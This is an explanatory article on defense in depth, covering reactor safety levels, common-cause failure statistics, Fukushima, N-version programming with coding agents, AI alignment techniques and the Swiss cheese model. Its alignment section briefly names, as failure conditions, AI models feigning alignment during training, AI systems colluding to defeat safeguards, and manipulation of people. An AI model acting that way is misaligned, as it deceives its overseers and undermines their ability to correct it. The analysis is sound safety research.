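# Defense in depth: layered safeguards from nuclear reactors to AI

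## Where layered defense came from and how a nuclear plant uses it

Defense in depth is protection by several safeguards, arranged so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to harm. The term was originally military. Nuclear engineers adopted it in the 1950s and 1960s and developed the idea most fully. Accident researchers later compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, and AI companies now cite defense in depth in their safety plans.

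Fire safety in a kitchen illustrates most of the terms used in defense in depth. A cook who stays by the stove prevents most fires. If a pan catches fire anyway, the smoke alarm sounds, an extinguisher may put the fire out, a closed door slows the flames, and the fire brigade deals with whatever is left. Each of these is a *layer*, which may be a device, a procedure or an organization. The door is also a *barrier*, a physical layer that holds something dangerous in or keeps an intruder out. A second smoke alarm adds *redundancy*, more than one means of doing the same protective job. If one alarm senses smoke and the other heat, the household also has *diversity*, different means of doing the same job, so that one flaw does not affect both. *Independence*, which is harder to achieve, means that one layer's failure makes another's no more likely. Two alarms on the same circuit are not independent,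 because one blown fuse disables both. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, the failure of several layers from one shared cause. If someone has moved the extinguisher to the garage, the kitchen has a *latent condition*, a weakness from an earlier decision that does no harm until something else goes wrong.

In *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, Drouin describes using several pumps instead of one as redundancy, giving them separate pipes and compartments as independence, and mixing motor-driven and steam-driven pumps as diversity. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016), a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), compares two ships. A ship with four reasonably reliable engines is less likely to lose all power than one with a single engine, however much effort goes into that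 engine. This holds only if the four engines do not share the same bad fuel.

### From the frontier to the reactor

Historians disagree about how old the military idea is. The strategist Edward Luttwak argued in *The Grand Strategy of the Roman Empire* (1976) that Rome changed how it guarded its frontiers in the late third century. Earlier emperors had tried to stop invaders at the border or beyond it. In Luttwak's account, their successors let raiders in and relied on forts and walled towns that could hold out alone until mobile armies arrived to fight inside Roman territory. This harmed the provincials, since the fighting took place on their farms. Many historians doubt that anyone in Rome planned this change. Benjamin Isaac argued in *The Limits of Empire* (1990) that the emperors had neither the maps nor the staff to plan strategy on that scale, and that many eastern forts guarded roads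 and policed the local population. C. R. Whittaker objected that a Roman frontier was a broad zone of trade and mixed settlement, which is hard to reconcile with any scheme of defensive lines.

The First World War is a firmer case because its armies wrote down their doctrine. Early in the war, commanders packed men into the front trench, where artillery killed them. After the battle of the Somme in 1916, the German army turned to what historians call elastic defense, which had a thinly held outpost zone, a deeper zone of strongpoints behind it, and reserves farther back, ready to counterattack. Attackers who took the first trench had lost men and used up shells to gain ground of little value. They then met fresh troops when they were most tired and farther from the cover of their own guns. The defenders gave up ground to gain time and wear the attackers down. The NRC's *Defense in Depth*,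 by agency historian Thomas Wellock, traces the phrase to the French and German armies of this war.

Reactor builders borrowed military vocabulary during the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program to build an atomic bomb. The engineers of the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, feared a radiation release of "explosive violence." According to the NRC historian, they responded with a set of "lines of defense": trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and power, and a backup to the backup shutdown system. They named this final device the "last ditch," and using it would have destroyed the reactor.

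A reactor's owners can sacrifice the machine instead of territory. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, openly accepted that trade in *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740), its 1957 study of the worst accidents it could imagine at a typical power reactor. The study estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The AEC's analysts judged such a catastrophe extremely unlikely, partly because of the reactor's layers of protection. A run of failures might destroy the core, "however expensive this would be to the owners," but the public would be safe unless the reactor vessel and the structure around it also failed.

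The phrase "defense in depth" came slightly later. Wellock found it first in a 1958 description of plutonium extraction at Hanford, then in a 1965 letter to Congress in which the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, applied it to civilian reactors. Meanwhile, the idea expanded beyond physical barriers. In 1967 Clifford Beck, the AEC's deputy director of regulation, told Congress of three lines of defense: high quality in design, construction and operation; systems that keep mishaps from growing; and systems that limit the consequences. Drouin and colleagues also quote the AEC staff's 1971 testimony, which said that more than one line is needed because engineers must admit that design and checking are imperfect, however excellent they are.

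The international version of defense in depth came in 1988 from the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of senior experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its third report, INSAG-3, published as the IAEA's *Basic safety principles for nuclear power plants* (1988), consolidated ideas that many nuclear programs already applied. The report was advisory and drew comments from 25 countries. Most were favorable, but some respondents doubted its value for countries with established nuclear programs. INSAG wrote in the IAEA's *Safety principles for nuclear power plants* that this disappointed it, because the major accidents up to then had shown that every country needed the principles. Although armies had devised defense in depth against a thinking enemy, INSAG deliberately left out war and sabotage because the right response would depend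 on national circumstances.

Two accidents shaped what the group wrote next. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while the instruments showed it closed. Coolant escaped, the operators misread the situation and made it worse, and part of the core melted. The containment building held, and no significant release of radioactive material followed. An NRC task force concluded that defense in depth was sound but needed to be applied better. It also found that engineers had foreseen extensive core damage and a large buildup of hydrogen, but had left both out of the *design basis*, the set of accidents that a plant's safety systems must be able to handle, because they relied on other safety features to prevent them.

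INSAG-10, the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), records the response. Plants prepared for the complete loss of a redundant system, such as all electrical power. They wrote emergency procedures that start from symptoms, so that operators can act before they know the cause. They also planned how to manage accidents that nobody had foreseen. The 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, showed that a plant needs an effective regulator and a "safety culture," INSAG's name for the attitudes that make safety an overriding priority. It also drew attention to lasting contamination and to emergency planning outside the plant.

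### Four barriers and five levels

A water-cooled reactor has four barriers between its radioactive material and the public. The ceramic fuel pellets retain most of the material. Metal tubes, called cladding, enclose the pellets. The steel vessel and pipes of the cooling system enclose the tubes, and the containment building encloses everything. INSAG-10 states that barriers alone cannot give the necessary assurance of safety because they need protection themselves. The five levels of defense provide that protection.

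| Level | Purpose | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design; high quality in construction and operation |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems; inspection |
| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis | Engineered safety features; accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Extra equipment and accident management |
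| 5 | Reduce the harm from a large radioactive release | Emergency response outside the plant |

A barrier is a physical part of the plant, while a level is a job that people, equipment and procedures do together. Levels 1 to 4 protect the barriers, and Level 5 deals with radioactive material that has already escaped them.

INSAG-10 lists a broken coolant pipe among the typical accidents that designers must plan for. The pipe carries pressurized water that removes heat from the fuel. Level 1 depends on the quality of the pipe itself, including the choice of metal, the margin between the load it bears and the load it could bear, testing, and maintenance. If the metal cracks anyway, Level 2 is meant to catch the crack while it is small. Inspectors examine the pipe at intervals, instruments detect a drop in pressure or water level, and the control systems or the operators correct the problem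 or shut the reactor down in an orderly way. If nobody notices the problem, or if the pipe bursts too suddenly for Level 2 to respond, the plant has an accident. At that point the third barrier is already open, but the two inside it are still intact.

At Level 3 the protection system acts automatically. It stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, initially at about 5 to 6 percent of full power, according to Wikipedia's *Loss-of-coolant accident*. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is 150 to 180 megawatts with the normal cooling gone. Emergency pumps force water into the core, while the containment holds the steam and anything released with it. Designers duplicate these systems, keep them apart so that one fire cannot reach them all, and vary their design so that one manufacturing flaw cannot affect them all. If Level 3 works, the plant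 is damaged but the public is safe. If it fails, the water boils away, the cladding overheats and reacts with steam to make hydrogen, and the fuel begins to melt.

At Level 4, the plant's safety systems are no longer adequate for the conditions, and the staff improvise within a plan. They may feed in fresh water from any source they can find, or vent the containment through filters to relieve the pressure. Some boiling-water reactors keep an inert gas in the containment so that hydrogen cannot burn. Protecting the containment now matters most because it is the last barrier. In most accidents, severe damage develops fairly slowly after the first failure, which gives the staff time to act. The decay heat also decreases during that time, which is the closest parallel in a reactor to wearing down an attacker.

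If the containment also fails, authorities outside the plant carry out Level 5. They measure radiation, tell people to shelter or leave, and control the sale of contaminated food. This is the last level, and some harm occurs even when it works well.

Some accidents don't allow this sequence. If the steel vessel around the core burst suddenly, the plant could have no independent level of defense left. For such cases, INSAG accepted a combination of precautions in the choice of materials, safety margins, inspections and site as a substitute. This is a weaker form of defense in depth because most of those precautions are meant to prevent the accident.

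### Rules for using the levels

INSAG put prevention first because engineers know how a plant behaves in normal operation. The further the plant departs from that, the worse it performs and the less they can predict. There is less agreement on how strongly to favor prevention. When the NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, separate views by individual commissioners included a demand that prevention be balanced with containment, which should fail in fewer than one in a hundred accidents with severe core damage. Drouin and colleagues note that this was not commission policy.

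A second rule forbids operators to run a plant with one layer missing on the ground that the others remain. All the layers must normally be available when a reactor is at power, and accident management may not be used to excuse defects in the design. Without this rule, people would neglect individual layers, because losing any one seems tolerable while the others remain. American regulators had used looser language. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, NRC reviewers wrote in 1976 that strength in one line of defense could "compensate in some measure for deficiencies in the others." The two positions are compatible if engineers make such trade-offs during design and operators never make them afterwards, though a manager who wants to keep a plant running has an incentive to blur that distinction.

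Experience with reactors during shutdown supports the stricter rule. Maintenance takes safety systems out of service, and containment requirements are looser. Designers had also studied these periods less thoroughly. According to the IAEA group, risk studies found that shutdown's contribution to the frequency of core damage was within an order of magnitude of operation's.

The third rule is to keep emergency plans for Level 5 even where engineers expect Levels 1 to 4 to contain any accident. INSAG held that dropping these plans would be inconsistent with defense in depth. Engineers judge a plant's safety by analysis, and an evacuation plan still helps if that analysis is wrong. Because the plan has to exist before an accident, INSAG wanted plans tested before a plant starts up and rehearsed throughout its life.

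### An unsettled term and a new kind of reactor

INSAG's scheme is one of several. Drouin and colleagues reviewed about sixty years of documents, most of them from the NRC and the AEC, and found that writers had used "defense in depth" inconsistently, each to suit the document at hand. Some counted two layers, some three, some five. Early writers mostly meant physical barriers, and later ones meant functions. The NRC's strategic plan referred to "successive compensatory measures" and its glossary to "multiple independent and redundant layers." These descriptions leave it unclear whether two duplicate sets of pumps within one system make one layer or two.

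Many of these differences are only in wording. Nearly everyone agreed that the layers should both prevent accidents and limit their consequences, and that they make up for what engineers do not know. More seriously, the documents contain almost no guidance on how much depth is enough, so an organization can truthfully claim defense in depth without showing how safe it is. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) provides a partial remedy. For each level, assessors list the safety functions, the possible threats to them, and the provision against each threat. They can use this list to find missing safeguards, but it does not establish how reliable the existing ones are.

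INSAG concluded in INSAG-28, the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), that all five levels still apply to small modular reactors, which are low-power units that owners may install several to a site. The measures at each level may differ with the design. These reactors contain less radioactive material, and many rely more on passive cooling, which tends to fail gradually. INSAG had assumed in INSAG-10 that future large plants would suffer severe core damage less than once in 100,000 years of operation, and that a major release would be at least ten times rarer. Some designers of small reactors claim that both would be about ten times rarer still, and some hope for looser rules on where they may build. INSAG warned that such small probabilities are hard to validate. It expected most of the new designs to need nearly as many measures as before,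 except possibly the very smallest.

Several small reactors side by side can also fail together, because they may share a control room or a pool and one flood or earthquake can strike them all. If a regulator sets its limits for the failure of a single unit, several failing at once would exceed them, so INSAG asked for safety analyses of whole sites. It added that, based on experience since 1996, a period that includes the Fukushima accident of 2011, plants needed adequate independence between the levels and more redundancy, diversity and protection against external hazards.

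## Why layers must not fail together

If layers fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is the product of their separate probabilities, so several mediocre safeguards can outperform one very good one. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare a single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred with ten worse ones that each fail one time in ten. If the ten are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that when one fails they all fail, they fail together one time in ten, which is ten times as often as the single good one.

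Most real layers fall between these extremes. For two layers with failure probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both fail is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the product rule. In the second, ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two layers' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. If each layer fails 10 percent of the time, both fail together 1 percent of the time when they are independent, 1.9 percent when ρ is 0.1, and 5.5 percent when ρ is 0.5.

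Correlation matters most when layers are reliable. If two layers each fail one time in ten, a correlation of 0.01 barely raises the chance that both fail. If each fails one time in a thousand, the same correlation raises that chance from one in a million to about eleven in a million.

When the layers have different failure rates, ρ cannot reach 1. If one layer fails 1 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, the maximum is about 0.30. At that maximum, the worse layer fails every time the better one does, so it adds no protection. ρ can also be negative if the layers tend to fail on different occasions, and both then fail together less often than the product rule predicts.

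### Counting shared causes

Joint failures of reliable equipment are too rare for engineers to measure ρ directly, so they estimate how often failures have a shared cause. The simplest method is the beta-factor model, summarized in the NRC's handbook for its analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025). The model divides a component's failure probability Q into an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a shared part, βQ. It assumes that any shared cause disables every component in the group.

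Suppose, for illustration, that a plant has two backup generators, that each fails 1 percent of the time, and that 5 percent of those failures have a shared cause. Both generators then fail from a shared cause 0.05 percent of the time. Each fails independently 0.95 percent of the time, so both fail independently about 0.009 percent of the time. The total probability that both fail is about 0.059 percent, roughly six times the 0.01 percent obtained by treating all failures as independent and multiplying the two failure rates.

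A third generator lowers the joint probability of failure only to about 0.050 percent, and adding more cannot bring it below that, because the shared cause disables them all. Keeping two generators and halving the share of common-cause failures would lower it further, to about 0.035 percent.

The model somewhat understates the benefit of a third generator, since a real shared cause might disable only two of the three. The NRC's plant models use a more detailed method, the alpha-factor model, with a separate parameter for each number of components that fail together. The handbook keeps the beta factor for cases where data are scarce or a simple estimate is enough.

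For real diesel generators, the shared fraction appears to be well below 5 percent. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, used 0.222 percent as a representative probability that an emergency generator at a US nuclear plant fails to start. The estimates for pairs of generators imply a shared fraction, β, of about 0.6 to 1.5 percent. Even so, both generators would fail together between once in 57,000 and once in 27,000 attempts, compared with about once in 200,000 under the product rule.

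The range comes from different assumptions about how plants test their generators. A plant that tests them one at a time has more chances to discover a shared failure than one that tests them all at once, and the industry's data do not record which method each plant used. The data are also sparse. Degonish relied on US records for 2006 to 2020, which Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) compiled in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*. For generators failing to start, these records contain one common-cause event, which resulted from an inadequate procedure, and about 145 independent failures. Degonish therefore had to combine the records with experience from other kinds of equipment.

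Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, counted 164 common-cause events of all kinds at US plants in 1997–2001 and only 13 in 2017–2020. The decline makes plants safer but leaves analysts with less evidence about the shared failures that remain.

### The flood at Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off all outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The three operating reactors shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 to 15 meters high reached the site, where the owner had planned for waves of about 6 meters. Seawater wrecked the shoreline pumps that carried waste heat to the sea. It also flooded the basements that held most of the generators and the switchgear that distributed their power. Only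 one of the plant's 13 generators kept supplying electricity.

The water also knocked out battery power at Units 1 and 2, so the operators lost most of their instruments and lighting there. Over the next few days the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted. Hydrogen from the damaged fuel caused explosions at Units 1, 3 and 4. Unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor at the time, and the hydrogen probably reached it from Unit 3 through shared ventilation pipes. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

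One flood disabled backup power, cooling and much of the equipment for managing a severe accident, so it defeated several of INSAG's five levels at once. Fifteen years earlier, INSAG had warned in INSAG-10, the IAEA report of 1996, that a fire, flood or earthquake could start an accident and also disable the means of coping with it. Doubling the number of generators in the same basements would not have helped, because the flood would have disabled them all.

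Three of the generators, one each at Units 2, 4 and 6, were air-cooled and did not depend on the seawater pumps. Those at Units 2 and 4 were in a separate building and largely escaped the flood, but their switchgear did not, so they could not supply power. At Unit 6, both the generator and its switchgear stayed dry. That generator powered Units 5 and 6, and the operators brought both reactors safely to a cold shutdown.

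### Matching the remedy to the cause

Separation and diversity protect a plant's safety systems against different kinds of failure. INSAG-10 prescribes separation against hazards such as fire and flood, and diversity against errors in design, manufacturing or maintenance. If a plant has two identical generators, one in a basement and one on a hill, the one on the hill can survive a flood, but a design fault can stop both from starting. Two generators of different designs in the same basement are less likely to share a design fault, but a flood can disable both.

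Failure records suggest where separation matters most. Across many types of equipment, Ma and colleagues found that failures caused by a component's surroundings, such as debris, heat or smoke, were about two to three times as likely to be shared as failures in general. Failures caused by faults inside the component were about half as likely to be shared.

Diversity can be less complete than it looks. The NRC handbook notes that different manufacturers do not necessarily use different designs. Pumps that are driven in different ways may also contain the same parts. In 1998, at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, the packing that seals the pump shaft failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps in the backup water system for the steam generators. The plant had a turbine-driven pump in case electricity failed, but the turbine did not protect against a problem in the packing.

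Distance makes safeguards less likely to fail together, but it does not remove every connection between them. Separate reactor units can still share designs, procedures and maintenance practices. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that about a tenth involved similar components in different units.

Independence also makes safety easier to check. INSAG-10 points out that if a plant has several independent levels of defense, each component needs only moderate reliability. Such components fail often enough for engineers to learn their failure rates from experience. To show with 95 percent confidence that a single safeguard fails no more than once in a million demands, engineers would need about three million demands without a failure. Three independent layers that each fail once in a hundred demands would together reach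 the same target, and about 300 failure-free tests of each layer would be enough to support that rate.

But testing each layer separately doesn't show whether the layers fail together, so the engineers have replaced a failure rate they couldn't measure with an assumption that the layers fail independently. INSAG listed common-cause effects among the things that are difficult to quantify, along with software reliability and some human errors, and gave designers the task of limiting their influence.

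### Programs written separately

Redundancy is difficult in software because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. *N-version programming* is meant to solve this through diversity. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. With three programs, the system fails if at least two fail on the same input.

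In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write, without communicating, a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, based on radar data and a list of mostly geometric conditions. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports that the programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Follow-up work attributed most of these joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in the geometry.

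The students could make the same mistakes without sharing ideas, because they all found the same parts of the problem hard. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical account of this effect in 1985, which Ghanem (2026) applies to AI in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. Suppose that 10 percent of inputs are hard, and that two programs each fail on 55 percent of the hard inputs but only 5 percent of the easy ones. Each program then fails on 10 percent of inputs overall. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on 1 percent of inputs. Instead, they fail together on about 3.3 percent, even if nothing else links them. Keeping the teams apart cannot remove this correlation.

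AI has made it much cheaper to produce many versions of a program. Ron and colleagues repeated the missile experiment with coding agents, AI systems that write and test software largely by themselves. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. In the million-input trial, two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many agents made the same geometric error. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

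Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the method is useful. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and voting is good at overruling a single bad program. Voting did little about shared errors. At the 95th percentile, a single program failed on 429 inputs and a group of three failed on 419.

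A broader study by Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern. They had twelve AI models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, and excluded problems that were too easy or too hard to be informative and programs that failed basic tests. On average, 88 percent of the remaining programs were fully correct. Majority voting raised this to 90 percent with three programs and 91 percent with five. That was only 43 to 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and the share fell below 30 percent when all the programs came from one model.

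Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference to which inputs its programs failed on. Using different models helped more, though their programs still tended to fail together, especially on unusual inputs such as the largest permitted values. The researchers inspected the code and found that programs with different patterns of failure often contained the same fault.

It is unclear whether better models will fail more independently. The strongest models that Nogueira and colleagues tested failed less like the other models, but most of the twelve were small or had already been superseded. Ghanem cites a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues that found the reverse, with models' mistakes becoming more alike as the models become more capable. A different kind of check may be a safer choice than a better model. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that a rule-based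 check paired with an AI reviewer came closer to independence than two AI reviewers did.

### Seven ways to align an AI system

Dung and Mai ask the same question about *alignment techniques*, methods meant to make an AI system act as its developers intend, and compare seven of them.

Three of them fit easily into the way companies already train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces some or all of the human raters with an AI that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalization, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the trained model will learn what the supervisor means and outperform it.

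The other four differ more from one another. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can do, developers train a new AI to reproduce the combined result, and the cycle repeats. In representation engineering, researchers look inside a model for patterns of activity linked to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. It might also serve as a check on other AI systems.

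Dung and Mai then consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or the loss of performance.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: early in training, a model starts pretending to share its developers' aims.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate to defeat the safeguard.
- Spillover: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
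- Evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalization: a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable to the condition. An asterisk marks a judgment that conflicts with their written discussion.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Evaluation | Generalization |
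|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes* |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear* | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no* | no* | no | no | yes |

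The three techniques that suit current training methods have almost identical weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and human feedback is vulnerable to five of those six. On this analysis, a company that layered all three would still be vulnerable to the same five conditions as one that used human feedback alone.

Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Together they leave only generalization uncovered, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. They also favor Scientist AI, which has few weaknesses apart from its cost. They suggest that publicly funded projects might pursue it, because companies under competitive pressure are unlikely to accept that cost.

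The conflicts between the table and the text affect some of these conclusions. In their discussion, Dung and Mai say that iterated amplification may be prone to both deception and collusion, which would raise its number of vulnerabilities from two to four. They also call high capability a failure mode for Scientist AI, because even a system without goals could manipulate people or help someone misuse it. For representation engineering, the table matches their main discussion, but they later mention deception as its only weakness.

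Dung and Mai call their comparison exploratory. It rests on theoretical judgment, and they did not test whether any of the techniques fail together. They count a condition as a weakness if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure, whether that chance is 2 percent or 90 percent. Two techniques that share a weakness might therefore fail on different occasions, and nobody can calculate ρ from the table. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring, safety testing and other controls that limit harm from a badly aligned system. They expect these controls to be promising additions because the controls work so differently from the seven techniques.

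Their advice on priorities does not depend on the details of the table. They argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as existing techniques. For example, if an existing safeguard fails 10 percent of the time, the two-layer formula gives a joint failure rate of about 4.4 percent after adding one that fails 5 percent of the time, with a ρ of 0.6. Adding an independent safeguard that fails 20 percent of the time instead gives a joint rate of 2 percent.

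## How organizations weaken their own safeguards

A manager who cuts a night shift, delays a repair or tolerates a shortcut can weaken several layers at once, often years before anything goes wrong. The best-known explanation of how this leads to accidents is the Swiss cheese model, which the British psychologist James Reason developed between 1987 and 2000.

### Slices and holes

James Reason began by studying everyday slips. In the early 1970s, he spooned cat food into his teapot. The mistake interested him because it wasn't random. He had been making tea and feeding his cat at the same time, and the two tasks were similar. In the 1980s, inquiries into disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger turned his attention from individuals to the organizations around them. In 1987, according to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), the nuclear engineer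 John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub, and Reason added holes to them. Wreathall took the idea of the planes from the nuclear industry's defense in depth.

The diagram in Reason's book *Human Error* (1990) had five planes, and only the last stood for safeguards. The others stood for senior decision-makers, line managers, working conditions and the work itself. On Wreathall's advice, Reason later changed "latent errors" to "latent conditions," because reasonable decisions can also create weaknesses. In 1993 he added a path from management decisions straight to the defenses, since accidents such as Challenger had happened without a mistake by front-line staff. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air safety investigation bureau, suggested the comparison with cheese.

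Reason adopted the image of Swiss cheese in *Human error* (2000), an article for doctors in the *British Medical Journal*. Each layer of defense is a slice, and its weaknesses are holes that open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and a hazard passes through them all.

Some holes come from *active failures*, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the machine, and their effect is usually brief. Others come from *latent conditions*, which designers, builders and senior managers create. These conditions can provoke mistakes, as understaffing and fatigue do, or leave a lasting gap in the defenses, as an untrustworthy alarm does. James Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes and latent conditions to the swamp where they breed. People can swat the mosquitoes one by one,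 but draining the swamp works better. The form of the next unsafe act is hard to foresee, but an organization can find and correct a latent condition before an accident.

### A midair collision

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev 154 airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. The collision killed all 71 people aboard the two aircraft, according to the official German inquiry, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses, in airspace that the Zurich control center managed.

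Several layers should have kept the two aircraft apart. One controller was working alone while a colleague rested, which was normal practice on quiet nights, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. Technicians were servicing the radar system, so the controller's screen no longer showed warnings of converging aircraft. The same work had shut down the main telephone lines, and the backup line was faulty. About two minutes before the collision, an alert went off at the neighboring center in Karlsruhe. The controller there tried to phone Zurich but could not get through, the Aviation Safety Network reports.

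With less than a minute left, the Zurich controller saw the conflict and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later the last layer, an automatic collision-avoidance system aboard both aircraft, signaled the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed the system, so both aircraft descended.

In Reason's terms, the active failures were the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the system's advice. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that investigators gave these as the immediate causes. The latent conditions were older. Management had tolerated one-person night shifts for years, and the rules on whether a crew should obey the controller or the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. The same maintenance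 work disabled both the alert and the telephones, so their failures were not independent.

In 2004 a man who had lost his family in the collision killed the controller. Three years later, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company of negligent homicide.

### What users made of the model

Reason's picture does not specify which holes an investigator should look for. In 2000, Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann supplied a list, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which they developed for US military aviation. It has four tiers, and the Überlingen collision provides an example of each.

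| Tier | What it covers | Example from Überlingen |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and rule-breaking by front-line staff | The controller notices the conflict late |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Fatigue, poor communication, equipment, surroundings | The alert and telephones are out of service |
| Unsafe supervision | Poor oversight or planning, known problems left alone | Nobody tells the controller what the maintenance will disable |
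| Organizational influences | Resources, procedures and attitudes at the top | Management accepts one-person night shifts |

The contradictory rules on collision avoidance fit none of these tiers, because the scheme covers only factors within the organization. Some later versions add a fifth tier for outside influences.

Medicine quickly took up the Swiss cheese model. In April 2000 the safety researcher Ronald Westrum told a US advisory committee about a conference where six speakers in a row had shown Swiss cheese diagrams. *Swiss Cheese Model*, from the US health-care quality agency AHRQ, uses the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. The slices include X-ray labels, the surgeon's mark on the patient, and a final check in the operating room, and haste in an emergency can weaken all three.

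In October 2020 the Australian virologist Ian Mackay applied the Swiss cheese model to COVID-19. His graphic had slices for personal measures, such as masks and distance, and for shared ones, such as ventilation, testing and vaccines. A "misinformation mouse" gnawed extra holes in them. The graphic explained well why an imperfect mask is still worth wearing. It did not show how much each measure helped, or account for the likelihood that people who reject one measure will reject others.

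*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, applies the Swiss cheese model to machine learning. Its slices are areas of research: robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, monitoring for hazards, alignment, and systemic safety, which deals with dangers in a model's surroundings, such as weak cybersecurity. This stretches the metaphor, because research doesn't protect anyone until someone builds the results into a system.

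There is little evidence that Reason's Swiss cheese model improves investigations. For *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005), Thomas Perneger showed the diagram without labels to health-care quality and safety professionals who had said they were comfortable with it. Only about half read the arrow as a path toward an accident, and 30 percent recognized an active error as one of the holes. *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2014) compared three methods on the 2007 train derailment at Grayrigg in England. It concluded that the method Australian transport investigators use, which is based on Reason's model, still examined the system as a whole. This modestly supports the model, but a comparison on one accident cannot establish that investigators who use it find more causes or that their recommendations prevent more accidents.

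### When a safeguard causes the accident

The aircraft at Überlingen could collide without either of the last two safeguards, the controller and the collision-avoidance system, breaking. The Tupolev descended on the controller's instruction and the Boeing descended on the system's, which brought them to the same height. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet when they hit. If the Boeing had carried no collision-avoidance system, it would have stayed level and the two would probably have missed each other. They would probably also have missed if both crews had obeyed the system.

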